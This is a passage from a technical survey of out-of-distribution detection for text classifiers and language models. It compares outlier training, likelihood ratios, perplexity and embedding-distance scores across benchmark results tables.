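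The table compares unknown-class F1 for learned boundaries and the same team's BERT version of the large-margin cosine method. The Stack Overflow data are titles of programming questions in 20 classes.

| ID data | Share known | Cosine margin and LOF (%) | Learned boundaries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 25% | 87.3 | 91.8 |
| CLINC150 | 75% | 81.2 | 83.9 |
| Banking77 | 25% | 70.4 | 84.6 |
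| Banking77 | 75% | 58.5 | 66.5 |
| Stack Overflow | 25% | 49.3 | 90.9 |
| Stack Overflow | 75% | 37.6 | 73.9 |

F1 for the known intents also rose in every case. The gain was largest on Stack Overflow, perhaps because LOF depends on local density and programming questions on different subjects look alike. The comparison did not include a simple distance score with its threshold set from ID text, so these results don't show that a learned radius beats a well-chosen global threshold.

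### Training on real outliers

Developers who have examples of OOD text can train on them directly, most simply by adding an out-of-scope class. CLINC150 includes 100 out-of-scope requests for training, the same number as for each intent. Even when Larson and colleagues trained on more out-of-scope requests, their best system detected only 66% of those in the test set, while BERT classified at least 96% of in-scope requests correctly.

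Outlier exposure is a less direct method. Kim and colleagues describe it as training on text from unrelated datasets so that the network learns to tell ID from OOD text. One common version adds a penalty when the classifier is confident about an outlier $\tilde{x}$:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid \tilde{x}) \,\Vert\, u\big).$$

Here $u$ gives every class the same probability, $\lambda$ is a weight and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The penalty is zero when the classifier spreads its probability evenly, so training lowers MSP on the outliers. It is also meant to lower MSP on other kinds of OOD text.

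Kim and colleagues warn that the network may learn little from outliers that are very different from the in-distribution text. A banking chatbot could learn to reject film reviews from their length or vocabulary alone, which wouldn't help it reject a question about mortgages.

### Pseudo-outliers made from ID text

Zhan and colleagues tested that concern by training BERT with an extra class and two kinds of outlier. The "open-domain" outliers were about half a million sentences from film reviews, business reviews and a question-answering dataset. The others were artificial embeddings, made by mixing the embeddings $h_a$ and $h_b$ of two requests with different intents:

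$$h = \theta h_a + (1-\theta) h_b,$$

with $\theta$ drawn at random between 0 and 1. The table gives F1 for the unknown class on CLINC150.

| Share of intents known | Open-domain outliers only (%) | Mixed embeddings only (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 36.9 | 87.8 | 92.4 |
| 50% | 28.8 | 85.0 | 90.3 |
| 75% | 48.3 | 80.4 | 86.3 |

Real sentences from other domains were a poor substitute for unsupported requests. Mixtures of ID embeddings worked much better, probably because they lie between the intents, as many unsupported requests do. But because each mixture lies on a line between ID embeddings, it gives no information about the directions that ID text hardly uses, which the Mahalanobis score relies on. The sentences from other domains may supply some of that information, which would explain why adding them to the mixtures still improved results by about five points. The choice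 of dataset for these sentences made little difference.

Some mixtures fall inside a known intent, so they can teach the classifier to reject valid requests. On Banking77, accuracy dropped sharply when Zhan and colleagues increased the mixtures in each batch to 5,000, alongside 100 real requests.

Whether Zhan and colleagues' method outperforms Zhang and colleagues' learned boundaries depends on the dataset. Its F1 for the unknown class is 0.5 to 2.4 points higher on CLINC150, but 4 to 11 points lower on Banking77 and 8 to 16 points lower on Stack Overflow. These figures come from separate studies, though both used BERT and the same proportions of known intents.

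Kim and colleagues made outliers from whole texts instead. Their method hides the word that a fine-tuned network attends to most, then the next, until the text's Mahalanobis distance exceeds that of the ID texts. For example, "Move 100 dollars from my savings to my checking" might become "___ 100 dollars from my ___ to my ___". They then trained a second network with the margin-based loss, treating the altered texts as an extra class.

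With the Mahalanobis score, adding outliers to the margin-based loss had little effect on CLINC150, where FPR95 rose from 11.2% to 12.3%. With only half the training data, it lowered FPR95 from 13.9% to 12.1%. FPR95 fell most, from 60.2% to 36.8%, with short film reviews as ID text and business reviews as OOD text. On unfamiliar news classes, the gain was less than one point.

Two of their further results show how much the choice of outliers matters. Hiding more words moved the outliers farther from the ID text and made detection worse. Leaving the gaps blank during training, instead of filling them with random words as the full method does, lowered AUROC on the smaller version of CLINC150 from 97.5% to 96.3%. Ordinary fine-tuning without outliers achieved 96.8%. The network may have learned to recognise the blanks, which never occur in real requests.

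### Outliers written by a large language model

An LLM can write outliers as fluent text. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 to write OOD texts. For far-OOD text, the LLM first wrote a few examples, then wrote more based on them. For near-OOD text, the prompt included ID examples. The researchers removed repetitive and poor-quality texts, then fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 to sort inputs into two ID classes and an OOD class.

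The two ID datasets were Civil Comments, which contains online comments labelled as toxic or not, and part of BeaverTails, which contains prompts and responses labelled as harmful or safe. The table gives FPR95 on real OOD text. "Best score without outliers" means the lowest FPR95 among MSP, energy and two refinements of energy, ReAct and DICE.

| ID text | OOD text | Best score without outliers (%) | LLM-written outliers (%) | Real outliers (%) |
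|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | Maths problems | 96.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Civil Comments | Programming tasks | 80.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Civil Comments | SST-2 film reviews | 61.9 | 10.2 | 0.1 |
| Civil Comments | ToxiGen, machine-written hate speech | 83.8 | 12.7 | 4.8 |
| BeaverTails | Maths problems | 24.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| BeaverTails | Programming tasks | 34.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| BeaverTails | Sexual content, drugs and weapons | 89.7 | 55.8 | 22.0 |
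| BeaverTails | Discrimination and hate speech | 91.7 | 66.4 | 50.6 |

LLM-written outliers worked as well as real ones for maths and programming, but clearly worse for the harder cases. In the last two rows, the detector still classified more than half of the OOD text as in-distribution.

The extra class can also reduce the classifier's accuracy on the ID task, which fell from 83.5% to 68.9% in the test with sexual content, drugs and weapons. Developers can avoid this by leaving the original classifier unchanged and training a separate detector. With Civil Comments and film reviews, a separate detector had an FPR95 of 8.1%, and accuracy stayed at 92.0%.

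A smaller LLM also generated useful outliers. FPR95 on the film reviews was 13.6% with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and 10.2% with the larger version.

The method of Abbas and colleagues still requires someone to know what kind of OOD text to expect, although they describe it as removing the need for OOD data. They used an LLM to generate a separate set of outliers for each test dataset, so a detector tested on maths problems had been trained on LLM-written maths problems. A deployed system will also receive kinds of text that nobody thought to generate for training.

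One experiment tested whether training on some kinds of outlier helps with others. A detector trained on synthetic hate speech and maths problems accepted none of the programming tasks at the 95% threshold, although it had never trained on programming. This is encouraging, but maths and programming are both technical and easy to tell apart from online comments, so the result doesn't show that a detector would transfer to an unforeseen kind of near-OOD text.

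The comparison also leaves out the Mahalanobis score and other embedding distances. Frozen RoBERTa had already detected several far-OOD datasets perfectly without any outliers, so the perfect results on maths and programming may not require an LLM.

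## Tests of language-model likelihood as a sign of novelty

The detectors described so far use a classifier's outputs or the positions of its embeddings. A language model provides a more direct signal, the probability of the text itself. A model trained on banking requests should assign a low probability to a question about sports teams. This method needs only examples of ID text, without class labels.

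### From next-token predictions to a score

A decoder-only LLM uses a softmax to give every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Multiplying these probabilities along a text $x$ of $T$ tokens gives the probability of the whole text, known as its likelihood. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log p(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of "pay my bill" probabilities of 0.02, 0.3 and 0.1. The likelihood of the text is their product, 0.0006, and the log-likelihood is the sum of their natural logarithms, about −7.4. Language-model training maximises the log-likelihood of the training texts, so fine-tuning on banking requests makes such requests more probable under the model. The simplest detector flags any text with a low log-likelihood.

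Fine-tuning matters because a base model's likelihood mostly reflects its pretraining text, and text that the pretraining corpus covers well can still be OOD for the classifier. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses a base model's average likelihood per token to estimate how well the pretraining corpus covers a statement, and finds that this average closely tracks how often the statement's word sequences occur in that corpus.

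The use of low likelihood as a sign of novelty is older than LLMs. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, Bishop (1994) proposed measuring how novel a neural network's inputs are, because novel inputs are a likely source of errors. He demonstrated the method on a system that monitors oil flow in pipelines. Later researchers credit him with the idea of fitting a probability density to the training data and rejecting inputs where the density is low.

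### The likelihood paradox

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested likelihood as a sign of novelty on images and found that it could fail completely. They trained a density model on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of ten kinds of object, and tested it on pictures of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower value means a more likely image. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 and house numbers averaged 2.39. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the log-likelihood of the house numbers was higher by an average of about 3,300 bits per image.

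The whole distribution of scores for house numbers had shifted towards higher likelihood, so a few odd pictures did not cause this. Two other kinds of generative model behaved the same way. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to the photographs than to house numbers.

Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argue that basic probability predicts this result. Suppose the ID data follow a Gaussian in $D$ dimensions with mean 0 and variance 1 in each dimension, and the OOD data have the same mean but a smaller variance $\varepsilon^2$. Even if the model has learned the ID density perfectly, the OOD data have the higher average log-density, by

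$$\frac{D}{2}\left(1-\varepsilon^2\right).$$

With 100 dimensions and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the gap is 37.5 nats. Nearly all ID points lie about 10 units from the centre, and nearly all OOD points about 5. The density is higher at 5 units, but ID points almost never occur there because so little of the space is that close to the centre. High density therefore does not mean that the training data contained similar examples.

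The Mahalanobis score is also a Gaussian log-density, up to constants, so it has the same weakness. In Müller and Hein's experiments, for example, an image detector accepted OOD pictures because their embeddings were short.

### How length reverses the ranking

A simpler problem with using likelihood to detect novel text is that it depends on length. Every extra token adds a negative number to the log-likelihood, so long texts are less likely than short ones almost regardless of content.

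Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) reported an extreme example in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*. (This is not the Zhang group that studied decision boundaries.) Their ID texts were newsgroup posts, which are much longer than most of the OOD texts. The table gives AUROC for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. In the last column, the score is the base model's likelihood divided by that of a copy fine-tuned on the ID text.

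| OOD text | Raw likelihood (%) | Likelihood ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Multi30K photo captions | 0.2 | 100.0 |
| SST-2 short film reviews | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| NewsCategory headlines | 1.4 | 100.0 |
| MNLI sentence pairs | 2.0 | 100.0 |
| RTE sentence pairs | 6.3 | 100.0 |
| IMDB long film reviews | 75.5 | 100.0 |

An AUROC of 0.8% means that a random short film review scored as more familiar than a random newsgroup post more than 99 times in 100. As with the bag-of-words classifier, reversing the score does not reliably fix this, because it would lower the AUROC for long reviews to 24.5%.

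A worked example shows how the ratio corrects the ranking. Suppose a newsgroup post has 300 tokens and a film review has 20.

| Log-likelihood (nats) | ID post, 300 tokens | OOD review, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, per token | −3.0 | −4.0 |
| Base model, total | −900 | −80 |
| Fine-tuned model, per token | −2.5 | −4.1 |
| Fine-tuned model, total | −750 | −82 |
| Log ratio, base minus fine-tuned | −150 | 2 |

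The review is less predictable per token than the post under both models, but both give it a higher total likelihood because it is shorter. The log ratio measures how much fine-tuning changed each text's likelihood. Fine-tuning raised the post's log-likelihood by 150 nats and lowered the review's by 2 nats, so the ratio gives the review the higher OOD score.

The ratio removes only part of the effect of length, because it is also a sum over tokens. A genuine newsgroup post of 20 tokens, with the same gain of 0.5 nats per token, would score −10. If most ID posts are long, a threshold set from them might be −50, and the detector would reject the short post. Some of the perfect scores in the first table may therefore come from the difference in length. Length can't explain all of them, since the ratio also detected IMDB reviews perfectly, and those average 230 tokens.

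These datasets also leave little room to show an advantage, because frozen RoBERTa, with about one sixtieth of the parameters, had already separated them almost perfectly using Mahalanobis distance.

### Why a ratio is the right form

The ratio is more than a repair for length. Suppose the true distributions of ID and OOD text, $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$, were known. Flagging a text $x$ adds $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ to the false alarm rate and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ to the detection rate. The best use of a limited number of false alarms is to start with the texts that give the most detection per false alarm, which means flagging every text with

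$$r(x) = \frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} > t.$$

To prove it, let $R$ be the set of texts that this rule flags, and let $R'$ be any other set with no more false alarms. Texts in $R$ but not $R'$ have $p_{\text{out}} > t\,p_{\text{in}}$, and texts in $R'$ but not $R$ have $p_{\text{out}} \leq t\,p_{\text{in}}$. The texts in both sets cancel, so

$$\begin{aligned} P_{\text{out}}(R) - P_{\text{out}}(R') &= P_{\text{out}}(R \setminus R') - P_{\text{out}}(R' \setminus R) \\ &\geq t\,\big[P_{\text{in}}(R \setminus R') - P_{\text{in}}(R' \setminus R)\big] \\ &= t\,\big[P_{\text{in}}(R) - P_{\text{in}}(R')\big] \geq 0. \end{aligned}$$

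The Neyman-Pearson lemma (1933) shows that no rule with as few false alarms detects more OOD text than a threshold on the likelihood ratio between OOD and in-distribution text. As *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) notes, this holds at every false alarm rate, so the ratio also gives the highest possible AUROC.

Zhang and Wischik reach the same score from Bayes' rule. If a share $\alpha$ of incoming texts is OOD, the probability that a particular text is OOD is

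$$P(\text{OOD} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{1-\alpha}{\alpha\, r(x)}}.$$

When 5% of texts are OOD, a text needs a ratio of 19 before it is as likely to be OOD as ID.

Nobody knows $p_{\text{out}}$, so every practical method has to substitute something for it. Zhang and Wischik show that many apparently different scores are ratios with different substitutes. Raw likelihood is the case where $p_{\text{out}}$ is the same constant for every text, which makes a string of random letters as probable an out-of-distribution input as a question about mortgages. The relative Mahalanobis score is also a ratio, because subtracting the marginal distance amounts to dividing one Gaussian density by another. *FLatS* (2023) computes a ratio from embeddings and estimates the OOD density from public corpora such as Wikipedia.

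### Background models

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, developed the ratio while trying to detect DNA from unknown bacteria. They trained an LSTM on DNA from ten known classes, but its raw likelihood reached an AUROC of only 62.6%. The likelihood depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a sequence, which varies between bacteria but is a poor indicator of whether a class is known.

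They suppose that an input has a background part $x_B$ and a semantic part $x_S$ that are independent, so that $p(x) = p(x_B)\,p(x_S)$. They then train a second model, the background model $q$, on copies of the ID data with some letters replaced at random. The replacements destroy specific patterns but roughly preserve overall statistics. If both models fit the background equally well, it cancels:

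$$\log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = \log \frac{p(x_B)\,p(x_S)}{q(x_B)\,q(x_S)} \approx \log \frac{p(x_S)}{q(x_S)}.$$

A low ratio signals OOD data. On the DNA data, the ratio raised AUROC to 75.5%. It also corrected the paradox in images, raising AUROC from 9.5% to 93.1% with CIFAR-10 as ID data and house numbers as OOD data. The method still relied on some OOD data, because Ren and colleagues used a separate set of OOD examples to choose settings such as the replacement rate.

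Gangal and colleagues were the first to apply the likelihood ratio to text. Their background model was a small LSTM trained on requests in which they had replaced about half the words. They drew the replacements from the vocabulary uniformly, in proportion to word frequency, or in proportion to the square root of word frequency.

They also trained a generative classifier, a language model that predicts each next word from the earlier words and an intent label. Adding up its predictions over the labels gives a likelihood that makes use of the labels:

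$$p(x) = \sum_y p(x \mid y)\,p(y).$$

The table gives AUROC and the false alarm rate at 95% detection. For SNIPS, the intents that make up about 75% of the data count as in-distribution.

| Score | ROSTD, AUROC (%) | ROSTD, false alarms (%) | SNIPS, AUROC (%) | SNIPS, false alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, raw likelihood | 95.4 | 18.9 | 81.7 | 54.6 |
| Ratio, uniform replacements | 94.7 | 36.7 | 90.0 | 44.6 |
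| Ratio, replacements by frequency | 93.6 | 42.2 | 94.0 | 27.0 |
| Ratio, square root of frequency | 96.4 | 20.1 | 92.7 | 35.2 |
| Generative classifier, raw likelihood | 97.4 | 10.9 | 85.2 | 44.6 |
| Generative classifier, ratio, square root | 98.2 | 7.4 | 94.2 | 22.2 |

Gangal and colleagues' results on ROSTD contradict their claim that the likelihood ratio always outperformed the corresponding raw likelihood. Without labels, two of the three background models lowered AUROC, and all three raised the false alarm rate. On SNIPS, every version of the ratio improved results considerably.

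Raw likelihood did far better here than on newsgroup posts, probably because requests in both datasets are short, averaging about seven words, so length distorts the ranking less. Labels also helped, and on ROSTD they improved raw likelihood more than any background model did.

### A pretrained LLM as the stand-in

A model trained on scrambled ID requests is a poor imitation of the messages people actually send. Zhang and colleagues argue that OOD inputs are nearly always meaningful human language, and that a pretrained LLM comes close to modelling all of it. Their score is therefore

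$$s(x) = \log \frac{p_{\text{base}}(x)}{p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x)}.$$

The Neyman-Pearson guarantee does not apply here, because the base model is only a proxy for the true OOD distribution. But the score is convenient, since anyone who has fine-tuned an LLM already has both the base and fine-tuned models. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation, which allows both models to share one copy of the base weights.

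They tested the ratio on near-OOD requests and compared it with Podolskiy and colleagues' RoBERTa intent detector, which they retrained on the same data splits. The table gives AUROC.

| ID data | Llama 2, raw likelihood (%) | Llama 2, ratio (%) | RoBERTa with intent labels, Mahalanobis (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 96.0 | 99.4 | 99.8 |
| SNIPS | 91.2 | 99.3 | 97.8 |
| CLINC150 | 82.1 | 91.7 | 98.2 |

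The ratio beat raw likelihood on all three datasets and nearly matched the labelled detector on ROSTD. The SNIPS result is less certain because it comes from a single choice of OOD intents (asking for the weather and booking a restaurant), and results on SNIPS depend strongly on which intents are held out.

On CLINC150, the ratio did worse than the labelled detector, with a reported FPR95 of 38.4% compared with 9.2% for RoBERTa. A larger model did not help; the 13-billion-parameter version reached an AUROC of 91.5%. The largest frozen Qwen3 model reached 90.3% using embedding distances alone.

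Zhang and colleagues suggest that the labels help more on CLINC150 because it has 150 intents. The variety of its requests may also be part of the problem. A language model fine-tuned on requests from ten domains learns how people talk to an assistant in general, so it also assigns a higher likelihood to unsupported requests, and the ratio then makes them look less novel.

Model size seems to matter at the lower end. Zhang and colleagues report that earlier researchers tried the same ratio with GPT-2, a much smaller model, and found that it performed worse than a method based on contrastive learning.

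### When the stand-in is wrong

In spam filtering, detection performance depends heavily on the model used to stand in for the OOD distribution. Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 2 only on legitimate messages and treated spam as OOD. In a second test, they also fine-tuned the other model in the likelihood ratio on spam. The table gives AUROC for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Dataset | Raw likelihood (%) | Ratio to base model (%) | Ratio to model fine-tuned on spam (%) |
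|---|---|---|---|
| SMS messages | 96.0 | 86.6 | 100.0 |
| SpamAssassin emails | 96.4 | 96.0 | 99.8 |
| Enron emails | 72.1 | 99.1 | 99.9 |

Raw likelihood did much better than the likelihood ratio on SMS messages. Spammers often misspell words to get past filters, and misspelled words are improbable under both the base model and the fine-tuned one. If such a message scores −8.0 nats per token under the base model and −8.1 under the fine-tuned model, its raw likelihood is very low, but the two scores differ by only 0.1 nats per token, so the ratio is little evidence of novelty. Emails in the SpamAssassin collection contain technical headers, which are also unlike ordinary language.

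The last column supports the theory, since a better model of the OOD text gives a better ratio. But the detector in that column is trained on spam, which makes it an ordinary spam filter. A support vector machine trained on the same kind of data reached 99.7% on the SMS messages with far less compute.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to detect questions outside a chatbot's speciality, using Llama 2 models specialised in mathematics and law. The OOD inputs were general-knowledge questions from SQuAD and BoolQ and questions about everyday physical tasks from PIQA. Short questions carry little information, so the researchers had the specialised model write an answer and computed the ratio in four ways. The table gives AUROC.

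| Chatbot and OOD questions | Question only (%) | Answer only (%) | Question and answer (%) | Answer given the question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, SQuAD | 21.4 | 63.8 | 65.3 | 73.9 |
| Mathematics, BoolQ | 13.0 | 61.4 | 63.6 | 75.1 |
| Mathematics, PIQA | 96.8 | 92.1 | 98.7 | 98.8 |
| Law, SQuAD | 24.6 | 90.8 | 20.5 | 39.2 |
| Law, BoolQ | 38.7 | 88.8 | 26.9 | 13.1 |
| Law, PIQA | 92.4 | 99.2 | 85.4 | 0.5 |

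Scoring the answer given the question worked best for the mathematics model but worst for the law model on two of the three datasets. Zhang and colleagues recommend the answer-only ratio because it stayed above 50% throughout, although for mathematics it was never the best of the four. Someone building a detector for a third speciality could not tell from these results which score to choose.

### Perplexity compared with classifier confidence

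Another way to deal with length is to average the log-likelihood over the tokens. Perplexity does this and then reverses the sign and takes the exponential:

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right).$$

A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. In the worked example, the base model assigns a perplexity of about 20 to the newsgroup post and about 55 to the film review, correctly indicating that the review is less familiar.

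Arora and colleagues found that this correction is essential. With long film reviews as ID text and short ones as OOD text, total log-likelihood had an AUROC near 0%, while perplexity reached 96.9%. They then compared perplexity from a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on the ID text with MSP from a fine-tuned RoBERTa model of similar size. The table gives AUROC for some of their 14 dataset pairs. SNLI, MNLI and RTE consist of sentence pairs, and DBPedia contains descriptions from Wikipedia.

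| Shift | ID text | OOD text | Perplexity (%) | MSP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | NewsCategory, 5 classes | Other classes | 60.2 | 78.9 |
| Semantic | DBPedia, 4 classes | Other classes | 75.4 | 88.8 |
| Background | SST-2 | IMDB | 97.9 | 66.2 |
| Background | SST-2 | Yelp business reviews | 98.7 | 57.5 |
| Background | IMDB | Yelp business reviews | 77.9 | 67.1 |
| Background | SNLI | RTE | 94.6 | 78.7 |
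| Background | MNLI | RTE | 68.0 | 76.5 |

Perplexity did better than MSP in 11 of the 12 comparisons under background shift and worse in both comparisons under semantic shift. In a further test with five genres of MNLI text, such as fiction and telephone conversations, perplexity did better for all 20 pairs of genres, and MSP never scored above 60%.

Arora and colleagues explain the pattern with the division into semantic features $\phi_s$ and background features $\phi_b$. If background features are independent of the label, they drop out of the classifier's probabilities:

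$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(\phi_s \mid y)\,p(\phi_b)\,p(y) \propto p(\phi_s \mid y)\,p(y).$$

Even a perfect classifier's confidence would ignore a change of domain that doesn't affect the label. Perplexity depends on every word in the text, so many ordinary words can hide a new subject. A simulation with Gaussian data showed both weaknesses even without training errors, and experiments on real text showed them too. Arora and colleagues appended increasingly long passages of unrelated text to film reviews, using one source for in-distribution reviews and another for out-of-distribution reviews. As the passages grew longer, detection improved more with perplexity than with maximum softmax probability (MSP).

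The Neyman-Pearson view gives another reason for the blind spot. Zhang and Wischik show that a detector based on the entropy $H$ of the class probabilities, a close relative of MSP, is a likelihood ratio with the stand-in

$$p_{\text{out}}(x) \propto e^{H(x)}\,p_{\text{in}}(x).$$

With two classes, $e^{H}$ lies between 1 and 2, so the stand-in is the ID distribution with somewhat more weight on texts whose label is unclear. Text from another domain is as rare in the stand-in as in the ID data.

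Perplexity can fail as a sign of novelty when text is repetitive, because a language model gives a phrase a higher probability once it has appeared. When the OOD texts were MNLI pairs with "and true is true" added five times, perplexity had an AUROC of 19.6%. Its AUROC was 4.5% for pairs of nearly identical sentences that differ by an antonym. MSP was close to chance on both, at 51.6% and 55.3%. Arora and colleagues warn that an attacker could use repetition to get text past a perplexity detector.

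Their comparison left out embedding distances, which Chen and colleagues added in their eight tests with RoBERTa and GPT-2. The table gives mean AUROC.

| Score | Background shift (%) | Semantic shift (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MSP, fine-tuned RoBERTa | 65.5 | 77.8 |
| Perplexity, fine-tuned GPT-2 | 74.3 | 61.0 |
| Mahalanobis, fine-tuned RoBERTa | 72.3 | 88.5 |
| Mahalanobis, frozen RoBERTa | 93.3 | 74.2 |

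Perplexity again did better than MSP under background shift and worse under semantic shift. But the frozen model's Mahalanobis score beat perplexity by 19 points under background shift and 13 under semantic shift, so perplexity was not the best choice for either kind of shift. Chen and colleagues did not test a likelihood ratio.

### Why averaging does not remove the effect of length

Perplexity corrects the average effect of length, but scores still vary more among short texts because each score averages over fewer tokens. *DetectRL-X* (2026) gives evidence from the related task of detecting AI-written text, where detectors look for unusually probable text. The average log-likelihood per token of human texts had a standard deviation of 0.83 for texts of 64 tokens and 0.42 for texts of 512. This eightfold increase in length cut the spread by a factor of 2.0, less than the 2.8 expected if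 tokens were independent.

A threshold set on long texts can have different error rates on short ones. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) used 200-token texts to set a threshold on average log-likelihood that should wrongly flag 5% of human texts. On 10-token texts, the same threshold wrongly flagged only 1.0% of human texts, but it also missed more AI-written text. Average log-likelihood varies more among short texts, which alone would have raised the false-positive rate, so the short texts must also have been less predictable per token, probably because the model had less context.

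An OOD detector flags improbable text, so the same two effects would add up and cause false alarms on short ID requests. The obvious remedy is to set a separate threshold for each range of lengths, which requires only ID text, but this can't make up for the lack of evidence in a short text. *How Short Is Too Short?* shows that the length needed for a given accuracy scales with the inverse square of the difference in average score per token between the two kinds of text. Halving this difference between supported and unsupported requests would mean the detector needs texts four times as long.

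Length may matter less for likelihood ratios. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) uses an unnormalised ratio to detect hidden inclinations, such as a love of owls, in a model's answers. Removing the statistical effect of answer length changed nearly every AUROC for single answers by at most one point, though one fell from 88% to 81%. However, the answers in that test came from similar sources, and newsgroup posts and photo captions differ far more in length.

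Averaging also does not settle which stand-in to use. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) found that detectors based on perplexity alone wrongly flag formal human writing as AI-written, because such writing is predictable too. Dividing by the likelihood under a model of human text removed the error and raised AUROC from 83.8% to 99.2% when the human texts were *New York Times* articles, but it also weakened detection of text from other AI models.

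## Embeddings of decoder-only models compared with fine-tuned encoders

A decoder-only LLM computes a vector for every token before it predicts the next one. Developers can use these vectors like those of BERT or RoBERTa, by measuring how far a new text lies from the ID texts. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) did this with four LLaMA models of 7 to 65 billion parameters. On banking requests from CLINC150, a fine-tuned LLaMA model detected OOD text far better than a fine-tuned RoBERTa. On the whole of CLINC150, however, Zhang and colleagues found that a RoBERTa detector beat Llama 2.

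### One vector for a whole text

The special first token can represent a whole text in an encoder but not in a decoder, which processes text from left to right. In "move money to my checking", the vector for "move" is the same whatever words follow. Only the last token's vector can reflect the whole request, so Liu and colleagues used that vector, taken from just below the output layer.

Pretraining shapes this vector for predicting the next token, so it may not summarise the text well. Some researchers average the token vectors instead.

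### Frozen LLaMA models

Frozen LLaMA models separated far-OOD text almost perfectly. When the ID text was SST-2 film reviews or newsgroup posts and the OOD text came from datasets for other tasks, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of at least 99.1% and an FPR95 of at most 0.7% at every model size. Frozen RoBERTa-large did equally well on the newsgroup posts, with an AUROC of 99.8%. It did somewhat worse on the film reviews, with an AUROC of 97.1% and an FPR95 of 15.2%, compared with 99.1% and 0% for LLaMA-7B.

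For a near-OOD test, Liu and colleagues treated half of CLINC150's 15 banking intents as ID and the other half as OOD, and did the same with the travel intents. The table gives AUROC.

| Model | Banking, Mahalanobis (%) | Banking, cosine (%) | Travel, Mahalanobis (%) | Travel, cosine (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, frozen | 89.6 | 89.1 | 89.5 | 88.7 |
| LLaMA-13B, frozen | 90.5 | 90.3 | 94.2 | 92.2 |
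| LLaMA-30B, frozen | 89.5 | 91.0 | 92.6 | 92.8 |
| LLaMA-65B, frozen | 95.1 | 95.6 | 95.9 | 97.6 |
| LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned | 95.8 | 96.4 | 98.0 | 97.8 |

Fine-tuning the smallest model cut the Mahalanobis score's FPR95 on the banking intents from 56.8% to 23.1%, slightly better than the 25.5% reached by a frozen 65-billion-parameter model nine times its size. Larger models were not always better, since the 30-billion-parameter model did not improve on the 13-billion one on the Mahalanobis score.

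### Generative fine-tuning

To build a classifier from an LLM, developers can replace its output layer with a classification layer and train it as they would train BERT. Liu and colleagues call this discriminative fine-tuning. Their main experiments used generative fine-tuning, in which the model keeps its output layer and learns to write the name of the class. They put each text $x$ into a template with a marker for the output, then trained the model to continue with the label's tokens $a_1, \dots, a_n$. The loss counts only those tokens:

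$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(a_i \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}).$$

For the request "what is in my bank accounts", the right continuation might be "balance". The model can classify without a new layer because it learned during pretraining which vectors go with which words.

MSP and energy need one logit per class, but a class name may consist of several tokens, so Liu and colleagues used the logit of each name's first token and renamed any classes whose names began with the same token. These scores worked poorly in frozen models, which often failed to produce a class name. With newsgroup posts as ID text, the AUROC of MSP was between 44% and 62%. After fine-tuning, LLaMA-7B reached 95.9%.

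Liu and colleagues compared generative and discriminative fine-tuning on SST-2, with far-OOD text. Every detection score performed better with generative fine-tuning, especially the distance scores, and the model overfitted less. In plots of the embeddings for newsgroup posts, generative fine-tuning separated the ID texts into class clusters, and the OOD texts stayed outside them. When RoBERTa was fine-tuned discriminatively, OOD texts from other domains had mixed with the clusters.

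The difference may arise because a new classification layer starts with random weights. Chen and colleagues reduced the damage to RoBERTa by training that layer first. Training the layer first in LLaMA would show whether the difference comes from the random weights or from the task of generating a label.

A better training objective can also limit the damage, without generative fine-tuning. On SST-2, fine-tuned LLaMA-7B had an FPR95 of 0.4% with the Mahalanobis score, but Zhou and colleagues' margin-based loss had already brought RoBERTa-large, which is about 20 times smaller, down to 0.6%.

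### Detection with one example per class

Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on very few examples. They limited the validation set, which supplies the reference embeddings for the distance scores, to the same number of examples per class. The table shows the results for the banking intents.

| Examples per class | Accuracy on ID intents (%) | Mahalanobis AUROC (%) | Cosine AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
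| 1 | 58.9 | 50.0 | 90.5 |
| 5 | 88.2 | 86.3 | 96.2 |
| 10 | 94.9 | 93.7 | 96.8 |
| All | 97.3 | 95.8 | 96.4 |

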